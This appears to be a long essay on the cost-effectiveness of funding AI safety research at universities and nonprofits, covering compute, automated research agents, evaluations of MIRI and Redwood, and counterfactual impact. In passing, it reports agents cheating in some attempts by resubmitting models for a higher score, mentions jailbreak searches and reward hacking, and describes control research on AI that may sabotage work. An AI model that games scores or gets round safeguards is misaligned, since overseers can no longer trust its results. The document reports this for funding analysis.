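Researchers can send questions to a company's model over the internet and pay for each one. This is enough to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) or to test whether a model behaves consistently. A university student and a nonprofit researcher pay the same price and see the same answers. Neither can normally inspect the model's internal signals, and the company decides which requests the model refuses.

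Some research questions require access to models that funding alone doesn't provide. A researcher who wants to know how a company's training made a model deceptive may need the versions saved during training, which companies rarely share. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a company lets outsiders study a model under agreed conditions. A donor whose main concern is the behavior of unreleased frontier models should give a university or nonprofit a lower quality weight if it has no such agreement. A nonprofit with good contacts at a company may get an agreement more easily, as may a professor whose former students work there.

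### Paying for compute separately

A donor can also pay only for compute and leave salaries to others. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has run a free cluster for safety researchers since February 2023. The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs and a team to help users, according to the center's *Compute Cluster*. The center reported that the cluster had supported about 200 users and 32 papers by November 2023. By the end of 2024, those totals had reached around 350 researchers and 109 papers with over 4,000 citations, according to the center's *AISN #45*.

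At Khandelwal and colleagues' price of just under $200,000 for a machine with eight A100s, the hardware would cost roughly $6.4 million, or $18,000 per researcher and $59,000 per paper. The Center's accounts would show the actual cost. Electricity and support staff would add to the total, while further papers since 2024 would lower the cost per paper. The full cost of a paper is much higher than $59,000 because other institutions paid most of the authors.

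It is harder to tell how many of the papers needed the cluster. In the Center's 2023 survey, 70% of the labs that responded said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without it. Labs that depend on free GPUs have a reason to say this, and some projects might have gone ahead on a smaller scale. Still, the papers include some influential work, such as an automatic method for bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4, then a leading company model. As of September 2025, the cluster accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so most students could no longer apply.

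Governments and universities run much larger shared machines. The Compute Index lists 23,536 recent Nvidia chips in JUPITER in Germany and 10,752 in Alps in Switzerland, compared with 440 A100s in Delta, an American academic system. These totals are a poor guide to what one safety student can get, because thousands of scientists in other fields share the machines. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that in the United States, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The National Research Platform pools GPUs that universities already own, according to GovTech. A donor may do more good by helping a group apply for public compute than by buying compute for it.

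Companies offer credits for their own services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive retraining and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Credits suit students well because they come with a working system that the company maintains. They don't help with theory or with studying another company's closed models.

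Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals included grants for research expenses alone, such as paid model access, cloud computing and data from human participants. Open Philanthropy promised faster decisions on some of these grants. The call was open to newcomers as well as experts, so a graduate student could apply for model access without also requesting a salary. Grants under the call typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. The call has closed, but other donors could copy the format.

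These schemes can be more cost-effective than paying for staff at a university or nonprofit when a capable researcher already has a salary and lacks only compute. Suppose that a student on someone else's fellowship produces 0.3 standard years of research without compute and 0.6 with $50,000 of compute. The compute grant adds 0.3 standard years, at $167,000 per standard year. Funding both the student and the compute would cost $187,000 for 0.6 standard years, or $312,000 per standard year. The compute grant is more cost-effective as long as it adds more than 0.16 standard years.

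If the student lacks a good question or a supervisor with time to talk, the same $50,000 adds almost nothing. A donor with $1 million would also need to find twenty students whom a grant that size would help, and checking twenty small grants takes far more staff time than checking one large one. A shared cluster, or a regrantor that already knows the students, avoids much of that work.

### When agents do the experiments

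AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known kinds of misbehavior in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the model's scores on several tests and tried again. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

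For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop each idea. They contributed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

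The agents were still much cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 an hour in pay. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 before GPU time, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. At 2,000 working hours a year, an hour of the MIT student's research costs a donor about $66, and an hour of the middle nonprofit researcher's costs about $186.

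AI agents lower the value of some inexpensive junior labor. A donor has little reason to pay a first-year student to try variations on known training methods by hand if an agent can try 150 of them for about $1,000. But somebody still has to decide what to measure and build a test that a model can't easily game. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the results. Building tests is slow, careful work that students can do, so a low-paid student may be worth more in a group that uses agents well than in one that ignores them.

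Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch when there is a score to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, concerns tasks with no reliable score, such as judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving researchers confident in an unsafe system. If that is right, experienced judgment becomes scarcer relative to the work that needs checking, which favors whichever institution has more of it per dollar.

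Whether agents shift overall cost-effectiveness toward universities or nonprofits depends on whose researchers gain more from them. Suppose each researcher has $50,000 a year for agents and GPUs. If this doubles everyone's output, the nonprofit researcher still costs 2.3 times as much as the student for the same work. If it triples the nonprofit researcher's output but raises the student's by only half, the gap nearly closes, with the same work costing $141,000 from the nonprofit researcher and $125,000 from the student. There is little evidence on which case is more realistic. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This is evidence against a large advantage from experience on problems with good tests, but it is weak evidence about problems without such tests.

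Cheaper labor also makes compute a larger part of the budget. Chen and colleagues' experiments cost little because each attempt needed only half an hour on one GPU. They expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works for days, and studying those would take many long runs. Their study already included an experiment that an outside group could not have run alone, in which an agent retrained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen took part through Anthropic's fellowship program, and Wen is at UC Berkeley, so their access came from an arrangement with the company rather than from the type of institution they belonged to.

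Some funders have begun to prefer compute to staff. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, along with compute and office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and asks applicants to rely on automation "instead of large team budgets". That preference makes sense for narrow projects with a clear measure of success. A new PhD student will need support for five years or more, so a donor has to guess how much junior research will be worth in 2031. Funding a postdoc or late-stage student for one year, with a good budget for models and GPUs, requires a much shorter forecast.

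## What universities and nonprofits have produced

Few people have tried to measure how much good AI safety research a dollar buys. The most detailed public evaluations are of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research. University safety groups have had much less scrutiny of this kind, so nonprofits' failures are easier to find but not necessarily more common.

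### Five papers from MIRI

In 2016 MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", mathematical theory about how a highly capable AI system should reason. Open Philanthropy found this work hard to assess, so it arranged a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered its best from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire was likely to contribute.

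Two technical advisers read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also served as outside reviewers. The fifth result had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Staff and advisers then discussed everything for a day.

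The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper on computer-checked proofs by MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who was then at the University of Cambridge. Open Philanthropy said the reviewed output was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

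MIRI spent between $1.65 million and $2 million a year at the time, or about $2.5 million to $3 million over 18 months. Funding an MIT student for one to three years costs a donor about $99,000 to $297,000 at 2025 prices. MIRI therefore seems to have spent between 8 and 30 times as much as the student would have cost. Judging the whole institute by this ratio would be much too harsh, because the money also paid for work other than the five items.

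MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the research, but a donor then has almost no evidence except MIRI's own assessment. The advisers' doubts about relevance are easier to check. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and ten years later every leading AI model uses deep learning.

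Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers at $250,000 to $375,000 each.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI even though MIRI's research had not impressed it. It thought its assessment might be wrong, in which case the work could be very valuable. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right values long before most researchers took an interest, and it had drawn capable people into the field. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Most of these reasons concern training, influence or rewarding past work. Open Philanthropy expected to give similar sums to good academic groups, but said it did not consider MIRI's research alone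 as valuable as theirs.

A year later, Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI a larger grant. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The main new evidence was a very positive review of the fifth result, "logical induction", which no outsider had reviewed in 2016. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

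One of five results can be worth more to a funder than the other four together. But a funder that asks enough experts will eventually find an enthusiastic one, and Open Philanthropy's advisers were still skeptical on balance.

### Redwood Research's first two years

Redwood started in 2021 and soon had one of the largest budgets of any nonprofit safety group. In 2023, an anonymous group that included two technical safety researchers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They called Redwood's output "underwhelming" for the money and staff time spent on it.

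By one count, Redwood had received just over $21 million. About two thirds was for its own work and one third for Constellation, an office that other organizations also used. Redwood had between 6 and 15 research staff over two years. Its website listed six research projects, and conferences had accepted two of its papers.

The critics admired one of these papers, *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how a small language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. But they considered it no more impressive than a paper mainly by two independent researchers or another by two PhD students. They acknowledged picking the best examples of academic and independent work, but said they had also picked Redwood's best.

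They also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group at Berkeley with about $3 million a year in funding. They wrote that Redwood's funding was 3.5 times as large as CHAI's, but its output was not 3.5 times better. That ratio appears to include the money for the shared office. Without that money, Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times CHAI's funding.

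CHAI had 24 research staff, and the critics thought around half of them worked on topics relevant to extreme risks. Dividing all of CHAI's funding among those 12 gives $250,000 each per year. Redwood's funding comes to $700,000 for each of its 10 researchers, more than even the high assumed budget for a nonprofit researcher. Some of Redwood's money paid for training courses, and some may have been unspent, so the true cost per researcher was probably lower.

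Pay explains part of the gap. The critics say Redwood pays junior and mid-level engineers $150,000 to $250,000, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the same area. They describe Redwood's salaries as two to three times academic ones, but these figures imply three to six times. The Redwood range also supports the $200,000 salary assumed for the middle nonprofit researcher, although it is now three years old.

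The sharpest criticism concerned Redwood's first big project, an attempt to train a language model that never, as far as anyone could tell, described someone being injured. The team used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it on them. In 2022 Redwood's staff wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal. The critics thought that this was predictable, because other researchers had failed at similar problems for nearly a decade, and that a better literature review would have saved time and money.

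Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, disagreed in the comments. He argued that any ambitious project can look doomed once it has failed, and that the critics' method would make every ambitious project look bad early on. He thought Redwood chose a good problem but took months to abandon approaches it could have ruled out in one or two. The critics replied that they objected to how the team prepared for the problem, not to its choice of problem.

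Redwood responded that its more significant work was causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether an explanation of a model's inner workings accounts for what the model does. The critics agreed that this was more novel than the paper they had praised, but doubted that it would lead to a practical solution. They reported that Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, acknowledged that growing so fast had been a mistake. The critics later estimated that Redwood could have produced at least the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, which would mean it received 1.75 to 3.5 times what it needed.

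Redwood's later work complicates the verdict. At the end of 2023, its researchers published a paper on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be trying to sabotage that work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute alongside Redwood as organizations working on control. A donor who stopped funding Redwood after reading the critique would have missed the chance to support this work. But Redwood might have had the same idea with half the budget, and there is no way to test that.

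### The dispute over academia's share

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), by Gavin Leech, estimates how much useful research universities produce in total, which evaluations of single organizations don't measure. Leech was a PhD student at the time, which he disclosed as a conflict of interest. He compared the dedicated safety field with academics whose work on other questions, such as how to make systems robust or easier to inspect, also helps with safety.

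He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that is relevant:

> relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of AI research directly on short-term safety, and SL is the part of that work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

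Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or the equivalent of 585 researchers. Leech cites a yearly roundup that covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019, most of them in or close to the dedicated field.

Leech then discounted the academic work by 80%, reasoning that people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. He considered this discount very high, but still concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's. The table compares the 585 academics, at different discounts, with 110 dedicated researchers.

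| Discount on academic work | Equivalent dedicated researchers | Academic share of all safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 585 | 84% |
| 50% | 293 | 73% |
| 80% (Leech's assumption) | 117 | 52% |
| 92% | 47 | 30% |
| 98% | 12 | 10% |

Buck Shlegeris, who was a researcher at MIRI for two years and later Redwood's chief technology officer, replied that dedicated groups did something like 70% of the work when weighted by value. With the numbers above, an academic's year would then be worth 8% of a dedicated researcher's year instead of 20%, a discount of 92%.

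Shlegeris thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. His main argument was that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) probably needs people who concentrate on it. Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades and two from the dedicated field in the previous year or so, and the latter two seemed more significant to Shlegeris. Leech had also called experienced supervisors one of academia's strengths, but Shlegeris thought most academic safety researchers had advisers without much insight into long-term alignment.

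Leech accepted that value would be a better measure than headcount, and later wrote of his own post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so doubling it to 20% doubles the academic contribution, and Shlegeris's 70% would then need a discount of 96%. If work on current systems is irrelevant to advanced ones, the academic contribution would be close to zero at any discount. One commenter, who signed as Vojta, found it plausible that lacking the right motive made research either 10% or 98% less useful.

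Neither Leech nor Shlegeris was comparing universities with nonprofits. Leech counted CHAI and other university centers as part of the dedicated field, and guessed that perhaps a third of the field's work was done at universities. If that third was of average value, university research makes up about 23 percentage points of Shlegeris's 70%. Adding the other 30%, if all of it was academic, would give universities just over half of the total. Nonprofits would account for only part of the remainder, which would also include the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

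The discount also doesn't apply to professors who already want to work on long-term safety, only to academics who work on something else. If a grant moves one of these academics onto a problem that matters for safety, and they do the work as well as a dedicated researcher would, their research becomes five times as valuable under Leech's discount and more than twelve times as valuable under a 92% discount. Someone who thinks little of ordinary academic AI research therefore has more reason to pay academics to change topic, as long as the research changes and not just the project's title.

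### More recent counts

The number of dedicated researchers has grown since that exchange. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. A commenter thought the newer figure was too low because it left out dozens of organizations. With 600 dedicated researchers and Leech's discount, academia would need the equivalent of 3,000 relevant researchers to contribute as much.

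Publication counts make universities look far more productive than nonprofits. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI safety articles with at least one author at a given institution. The table gives the counts for 2019 to 2024 from the Observatory's *AI safety*.

| Institution | AI safety articles | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|
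| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |

Carnegie Mellon averaged about 108 articles a year. According to the roundup that Leech used, the entire dedicated field produced about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019. One university can hardly have done twice as much as the whole field, so the Observatory must be using a much broader definition of safety. The totals don't show how many of the 646 articles concern advanced AI, which a donor who cares mainly about that subject would want to know.

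The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, according to the Observatory, and Carnegie Mellon came first when it counted only highly cited ones. A nonprofit with ten researchers could not publish enough articles to rank near them, however good its work.

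A narrower review by Arb Research, a firm that Leech co-founded, covers technical work to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It organizes about 800 links by research topic. The researchers spent about two hours on each entry and say the review mostly captures work that is already easy to write a paper about. Coefficient Giving paid for the review.

The review's staff estimates show how little can be learned from counting papers per person. The review estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on unlearning and lists 18 outputs, or between 0.4 and 1.8 per person. It puts more than 500 people on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models after looking at what they produce, and lists fewer than 50 outputs, or less than one for every ten people. Most of those 500 work on post-training at AI companies, where their main job is to improve a product rather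 than publish papers.

### Papers per million dollars

Four groups have enough public information for a rough calculation. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes a grant program that awarded $7.1 million to 37 research teams, many led by academics. According to the report, the teams had already published "scores" of papers, which the table shows as an estimated 40 to 100.

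The Redwood critics used Sergey Levine's robot learning lab at Berkeley as a benchmark. They counted 30 papers from the lab in 2022 and judged five comparable in quality to Redwood's. They didn't give the lab's budget, but its 22 graduate students and two postdocs would cost about $2.3 million a year at the university prices given earlier with 10% overhead. This estimate excludes the lab's 29 part-time undergraduates and its equipment.

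| Group | Money | Output | Output per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 18 months to 2016 | $2.5–3 million | 5 papers and results | 1.7–2.0 |
| Future of Life Institute grants, to end of 2016 | $7.1 million | 40–100 papers | 6–14 |
| Redwood, about two years to early 2023 | $14 million | 2 conference papers | 0.14 |
| Levine's lab, 2022 | $2.3 million (estimated) | 30 papers | 13 |

Levine's lab produced roughly 90 times as many papers per dollar as Redwood. Counting only the lab's five comparable papers reduces the ratio to 15, and also counting all six of Redwood's listed projects reduces it to 5. The critics acknowledge that the lab's papers are less relevant to alignment. If only a third of the papers' value carries over to safety, the ratio falls below 2. None of these adjustments is unreasonable, and together they remove nearly all of the university's advantage.

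The count is also a poor measure of which Redwood projects were most valuable. One of the two conference papers came from the adversarial training project, which had missed its main goal. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood considered more significant, is not counted because no conference had published it.

Timing distorts the other rows. Open Philanthropy (2017), which contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute program, noted in April that the projects had been running for a year and a half, so many would still have had papers to come. MIRI chose its five items as its best, so a count of five understates how much it wrote.

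Shared authorship also makes it hard to credit papers to one institution. The Redwood critics compared one nonprofit paper with one by independent researchers and one by PhD students, but Steinhardt is an author of all three. The paper that most impressed MIRI's reviewers also had an author at a university. If each institution claims full credit for a paper, donors to each will think they funded all of it. Splitting the credit equally is also misleading if, for example, a professor gave ten hours of advice and an engineer worked for ten months.

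Citations per dollar would have the same faults and would also favor older papers and popular topics. Papers that used the Center for AI Safety's shared cluster have received about 625 citations per $1 million of estimated hardware cost, but this looks cost-effective mainly because the estimate excludes the authors' pay.

A donor can learn more by choosing a few papers from each group and asking outside experts how much they would have paid for them. The MIRI review did something similar, but it took enough staff time that the approach makes sense for a $1.5 million grant and not for a $50,000 one. One published model instead assigns explicit weights to different kinds of researchers, though those weights are also judgments.

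### Why they produce different things

Professors without tenure need papers to keep their jobs, and students need novel results for a thesis. Neither has much reason to spend a year repeating someone else's safety test, even if a company relies on the result. Students also have reason to choose questions they can answer within months using current models. Leech, while arguing that academia is important, listed the pressure to publish quickly, short-term thinking and conformity among its faults.

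A nonprofit doesn't have to publish its research. Redwood left much of its work unpublished and posted other results only on a forum that few people outside the safety community read. The critics estimated that writing up a project takes 10% to 20% of the time spent on it. At 15%, a group that never writes anything up gets about 18% more research time per dollar, but other researchers can't check or build on its results. After hearing from people who had seen Redwood's unpublished work, the critics believed it was generally weaker than the published work.

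Redwood also had little need to convince people who didn't already know its work. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had staff working in the office Redwood ran and one of its chief executives on Redwood's board, so it could see the research without waiting for a paper. A professor usually has to persuade several funders and a tenure committee, most of whom know the work only through publications. This makes the professor more cautious, but it also makes one funder's mistake matter less.

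Tenure weakens these pressures. A tenured professor can spend ten years on an important problem that nobody else will fund, or on a method that stopped being promising after two. The critics had seen academic labs "ossify behind a single sub-par agenda", and gave Redwood some credit for changing course. However, Redwood shifted its main focus at least twice and let several people go each time.

Universities and nonprofits also divide labor differently. Academic credit goes mostly to a paper's first author, so five students have good reason to write five papers instead of building one shared tool, whereas a nonprofit can assign five engineers to the tool. In interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, university researchers developed LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a single prediction. This was work that a small team could do. Chris Olah and his colleagues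 at OpenAI and Anthropic did much of the early work on tracing the mechanisms inside large models, which took more people and engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, though, and a nonprofit would need a similar team to have the same advantage.

A research group needs supervision as well as enough people. Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers for a short interpretability program, and the critics heard that many of the projects failed because nobody experienced had time to guide them. Open Philanthropy's advisers made a similar point about MIRI when they distinguished supervised from unsupervised students. A professor with fifteen students and a nonprofit with fifteen new engineers can both have this problem. A donor can ask the junior staff, who are probably the best source, how many hours a week an experienced researcher spends with each of them.

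## What would have happened without the grant

Professors who report to a donor usually list every paper the grant helped pay for. Some of those papers would have appeared anyway with a different funder. The counterfactual share excludes them, and it is harder to estimate than cost because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

### Four outcomes of a university grant

In the opening comparison, an invented $1 million grant paid for ten researcher-years in a university group, worth four standard years. How much of that work the grant added depends on which of four things would have happened without it.

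Without the grant, a government agency or another donor might have funded the same safety work. In that case, the grant adds no research directly, and its effect is whatever the other funder achieves with the money it saved.

The grant might lead the professor to switch to safety from another topic. It would then add almost all of the four standard years, since we subtract only what the old work would have contributed to safety. If the old work was a tenth as useful for safety, the grant adds 3.6 standard years.

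The group might grow. New students and postdocs do extra research, but some of them would have worked on safety in another group. If that applies to a quarter of their work, the grant adds 3.0 standard years. (This ignores the supervision that the existing students lose.)

Finally, a university department that had planned to support the project's students might spend that money on students in another field once a donor pays for them. If the department withdraws $600,000, the project has only $400,000 more than it would have had without the grant, and the grant adds 1.6 standard years.

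| Outcome | Standard years added | Assumed chance | Expected standard years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same work on other money | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Professor moves from another topic | 3.6 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Group grows | 3.0 | 35% | 1.05 |
| University shifts its own money | 1.6 | 15% | 0.24 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.01 |

The grant adds two of the four standard years, a counterfactual share of one half, as in the opening comparison. This result is most sensitive to the chance that other money would have paid for the same work. If that chance is 60% and the other three chances shrink in proportion, the grant adds 1.15 standard years at about $870,000 each. If it is 10%, the grant adds 2.6 standard years at about $390,000 each.

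Real grants often mix these outcomes. Many US departments promise PhD students several years of support, so a student without a research grant often teaches for a stipend instead of leaving. Suppose such a student would spend 50% of their working time on a safety project while teaching, and 90% with a grant. A year of funding then adds 0.4 of a researcher-year, even though the student will credit the grant with 0.9 in their thesis. The department can also use the teaching stipend to pay somebody else.

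A donor can ask which of a professor's other applications are pending, which students have already been promised funding, and what each student would do next year if the donor said no. Professors have a reason to answer that everything depends on the grant, so their funding history is better evidence. A professor who has kept the same project going for six years with money from four funders could probably find another.

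### What grants add to output

Economists have studied this question by comparing scientists who won a grant with similar scientists who did not. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the standard research grant of the NIH, which funds medical research in the US. Reviewers score each application, and the score needed to win varies. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

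Jacob and Lefgren found that winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years. That was a 7% increase, which implies that the typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without the grant. They say the result fits a competitive funding market, in which scientists who are turned down for one grant find money elsewhere.

Rejected applicants may have replaced most of the money from other sources. If they did, both groups had similar budgets, and the comparison mainly shows that little depended on one funder's decision. We therefore can't conclude from it that a paper costs $1.7 million.

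Grants to junior scientists made a proportionally larger difference, probably because postdocs have fewer other sources of funding. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, found that a postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one additional publication in five years, but for postdocs this was a 20% increase. A fellowship supports one person and costs far less. Even at today's price of about $97,000 a year for an MIT postdoc on a capped grant, three years would cost $290,000, about a sixth of $1.7 million.

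Studies of young scientists disagree. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and rejected applicants in a Russian medical grant competition and found that winning led to no additional articles or citations. Combining the Russian data with similar studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect. The study attributes even this effect to winners who already published a lot and would have matured anyway.

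More money also doesn't seem to make the papers better. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) found that laboratories with more funding published more, but the average citation impact of their papers barely changed. The best papers came from better-funded laboratories, but this link held for funding that arrived after the paper as well as before, which suggests that strong work attracts funding. A donor who pays a group to grow should probably expect more work of similar quality.

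### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Publication counts don't show whether a grant changed what a scientist studied. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied this using NIH calls for research on a particular topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. Each call typically set aside $2 million to $3 million. He examined how a scientist's decision to apply depended on how much money the call offered and how closely it matched their earlier work. If scientists who work on distant topics apply only when a lot of money is available, we can estimate how much more money it takes to attract them.

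According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, which is more than any of NIH's common grants provides. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Myers called a change of that size "qualitatively small".

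Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how well a call matched their existing work than on how much money it offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also checked whether the winners did what NIH wanted. He explains in an online appendix that NIH reviews applications by scientific field but funds them by disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances if one disease institute has more money than another. Comparing such proposals, he found that winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

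In the published version, Myers concludes that targeted research may be more than worth its extra cost because more productive scientists pursue grants for it.

At NIH prices, a donor with $1 million can't pay for a large change in a professor's research direction, but can look for a professor who needs to make only a small one. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unusual inputs may need little persuasion to study why language models do. However, a professor who already works on language model safety may well have done the project without the grant. The most promising candidates are probably professors who have the right skills but no plan to use them on safety.

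### From medicine to AI

Changing topic is probably much easier in AI than in medicine. A medical laboratory may have animals, specialized equipment and staff trained to use it, while an AI group can study a new question about language models on the same GPUs. Switching is still hard for AI professors, who have a reputation and years of reading in their old topic. The $4 million figure is therefore better treated as evidence that professors don't follow money easily than as an estimate for computer science.

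The 7% increase in publications probably understates what a safety grant adds. Jacob and Lefgren count papers on any topic, so their data show no loss if a rejected professor writes the same number of papers on recommendation systems, but a safety donor loses all the safety work. Medical researchers in the 1990s also had many possible funders for the same topic. Fewer funders support long-term AI safety, although AI professors can sometimes get money from companies.

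The NIH results also come from applicants near the cutoff and from a period that ended in 2000. They provide little evidence about an exceptional professor, or about one who would never have applied to a safety funder without an invitation. The contrast between postdocs and established scientists seems more likely to hold in AI safety, because it depends on who has alternatives and not on anything particular to medicine.

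### Where nonprofit staff would have worked

A nonprofit can depend on one donor to survive. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If such a donor withdrew and nobody replaced it, the nonprofit might close, so the counterfactual share looks like 100%.

Without the grant, the researchers would still have worked somewhere. Suppose a nonprofit researcher does one standard year of safety work per calendar year. Without the nonprofit, there is a 40% chance they would join an AI company's safety team and be just as productive, a 20% chance they would join a university group and do 0.8 standard years, and a 40% chance they would leave the field. On average, they would do 0.56 standard years anyway, so the nonprofit adds only 0.44.

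That calculation underestimates what the nonprofit adds, because a company that wants to fill a post will usually hire someone else if our researcher doesn't take it. Suppose the next candidate is 80% as good and would otherwise work outside safety. Our researcher would then add only 0.2 standard years by taking the company job. The expected loss from drawing the researcher away falls from 0.56 to 0.24, so the nonprofit adds 0.76, close to the 0.75 we assumed in the opening comparison.

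The counterfactual share drops again if the nonprofit pays enough to attract someone whom no company could easily replace. Donors who encourage nonprofits to hire the best people from company safety teams can therefore expect a lower share, though these people may also do better or more open work outside the company.

The donor's share of the budget also matters. A group that already has $36 million would exist without another $1 million, so the effect of adding that much depends on what the next three or so hires would otherwise do, and whether the group would have hired them anyway from its reserves.

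### Donors displacing one another

When one donor pays for a project that another would have funded, the second donor has money left over. The first donor's gift, in effect, pays for whatever the second donor chooses next.

Suppose a $1 million project adds three standard years. There is a 60% chance that another safety donor would have paid for it, and that donor's next choice adds two. The expected value of the gift is

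> 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 standard years

so displacement costs a fifth of the project's value. Now suppose that the other funder is a government agency, which would spend the money on ordinary computer science that contributes 0.1 standard years to safety. The same calculation gives only 1.26. Displacing another safety donor does less damage because the money stays in the field. This is a reason to worry more about displacement in universities, which have many general funders, than in nonprofits, which mostly have safety donors.

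Donors can also hold back because each expects the other to pay, and a good group can run out of money while they wait. Avoiding this delay is usually worth a short conversation between the donors.

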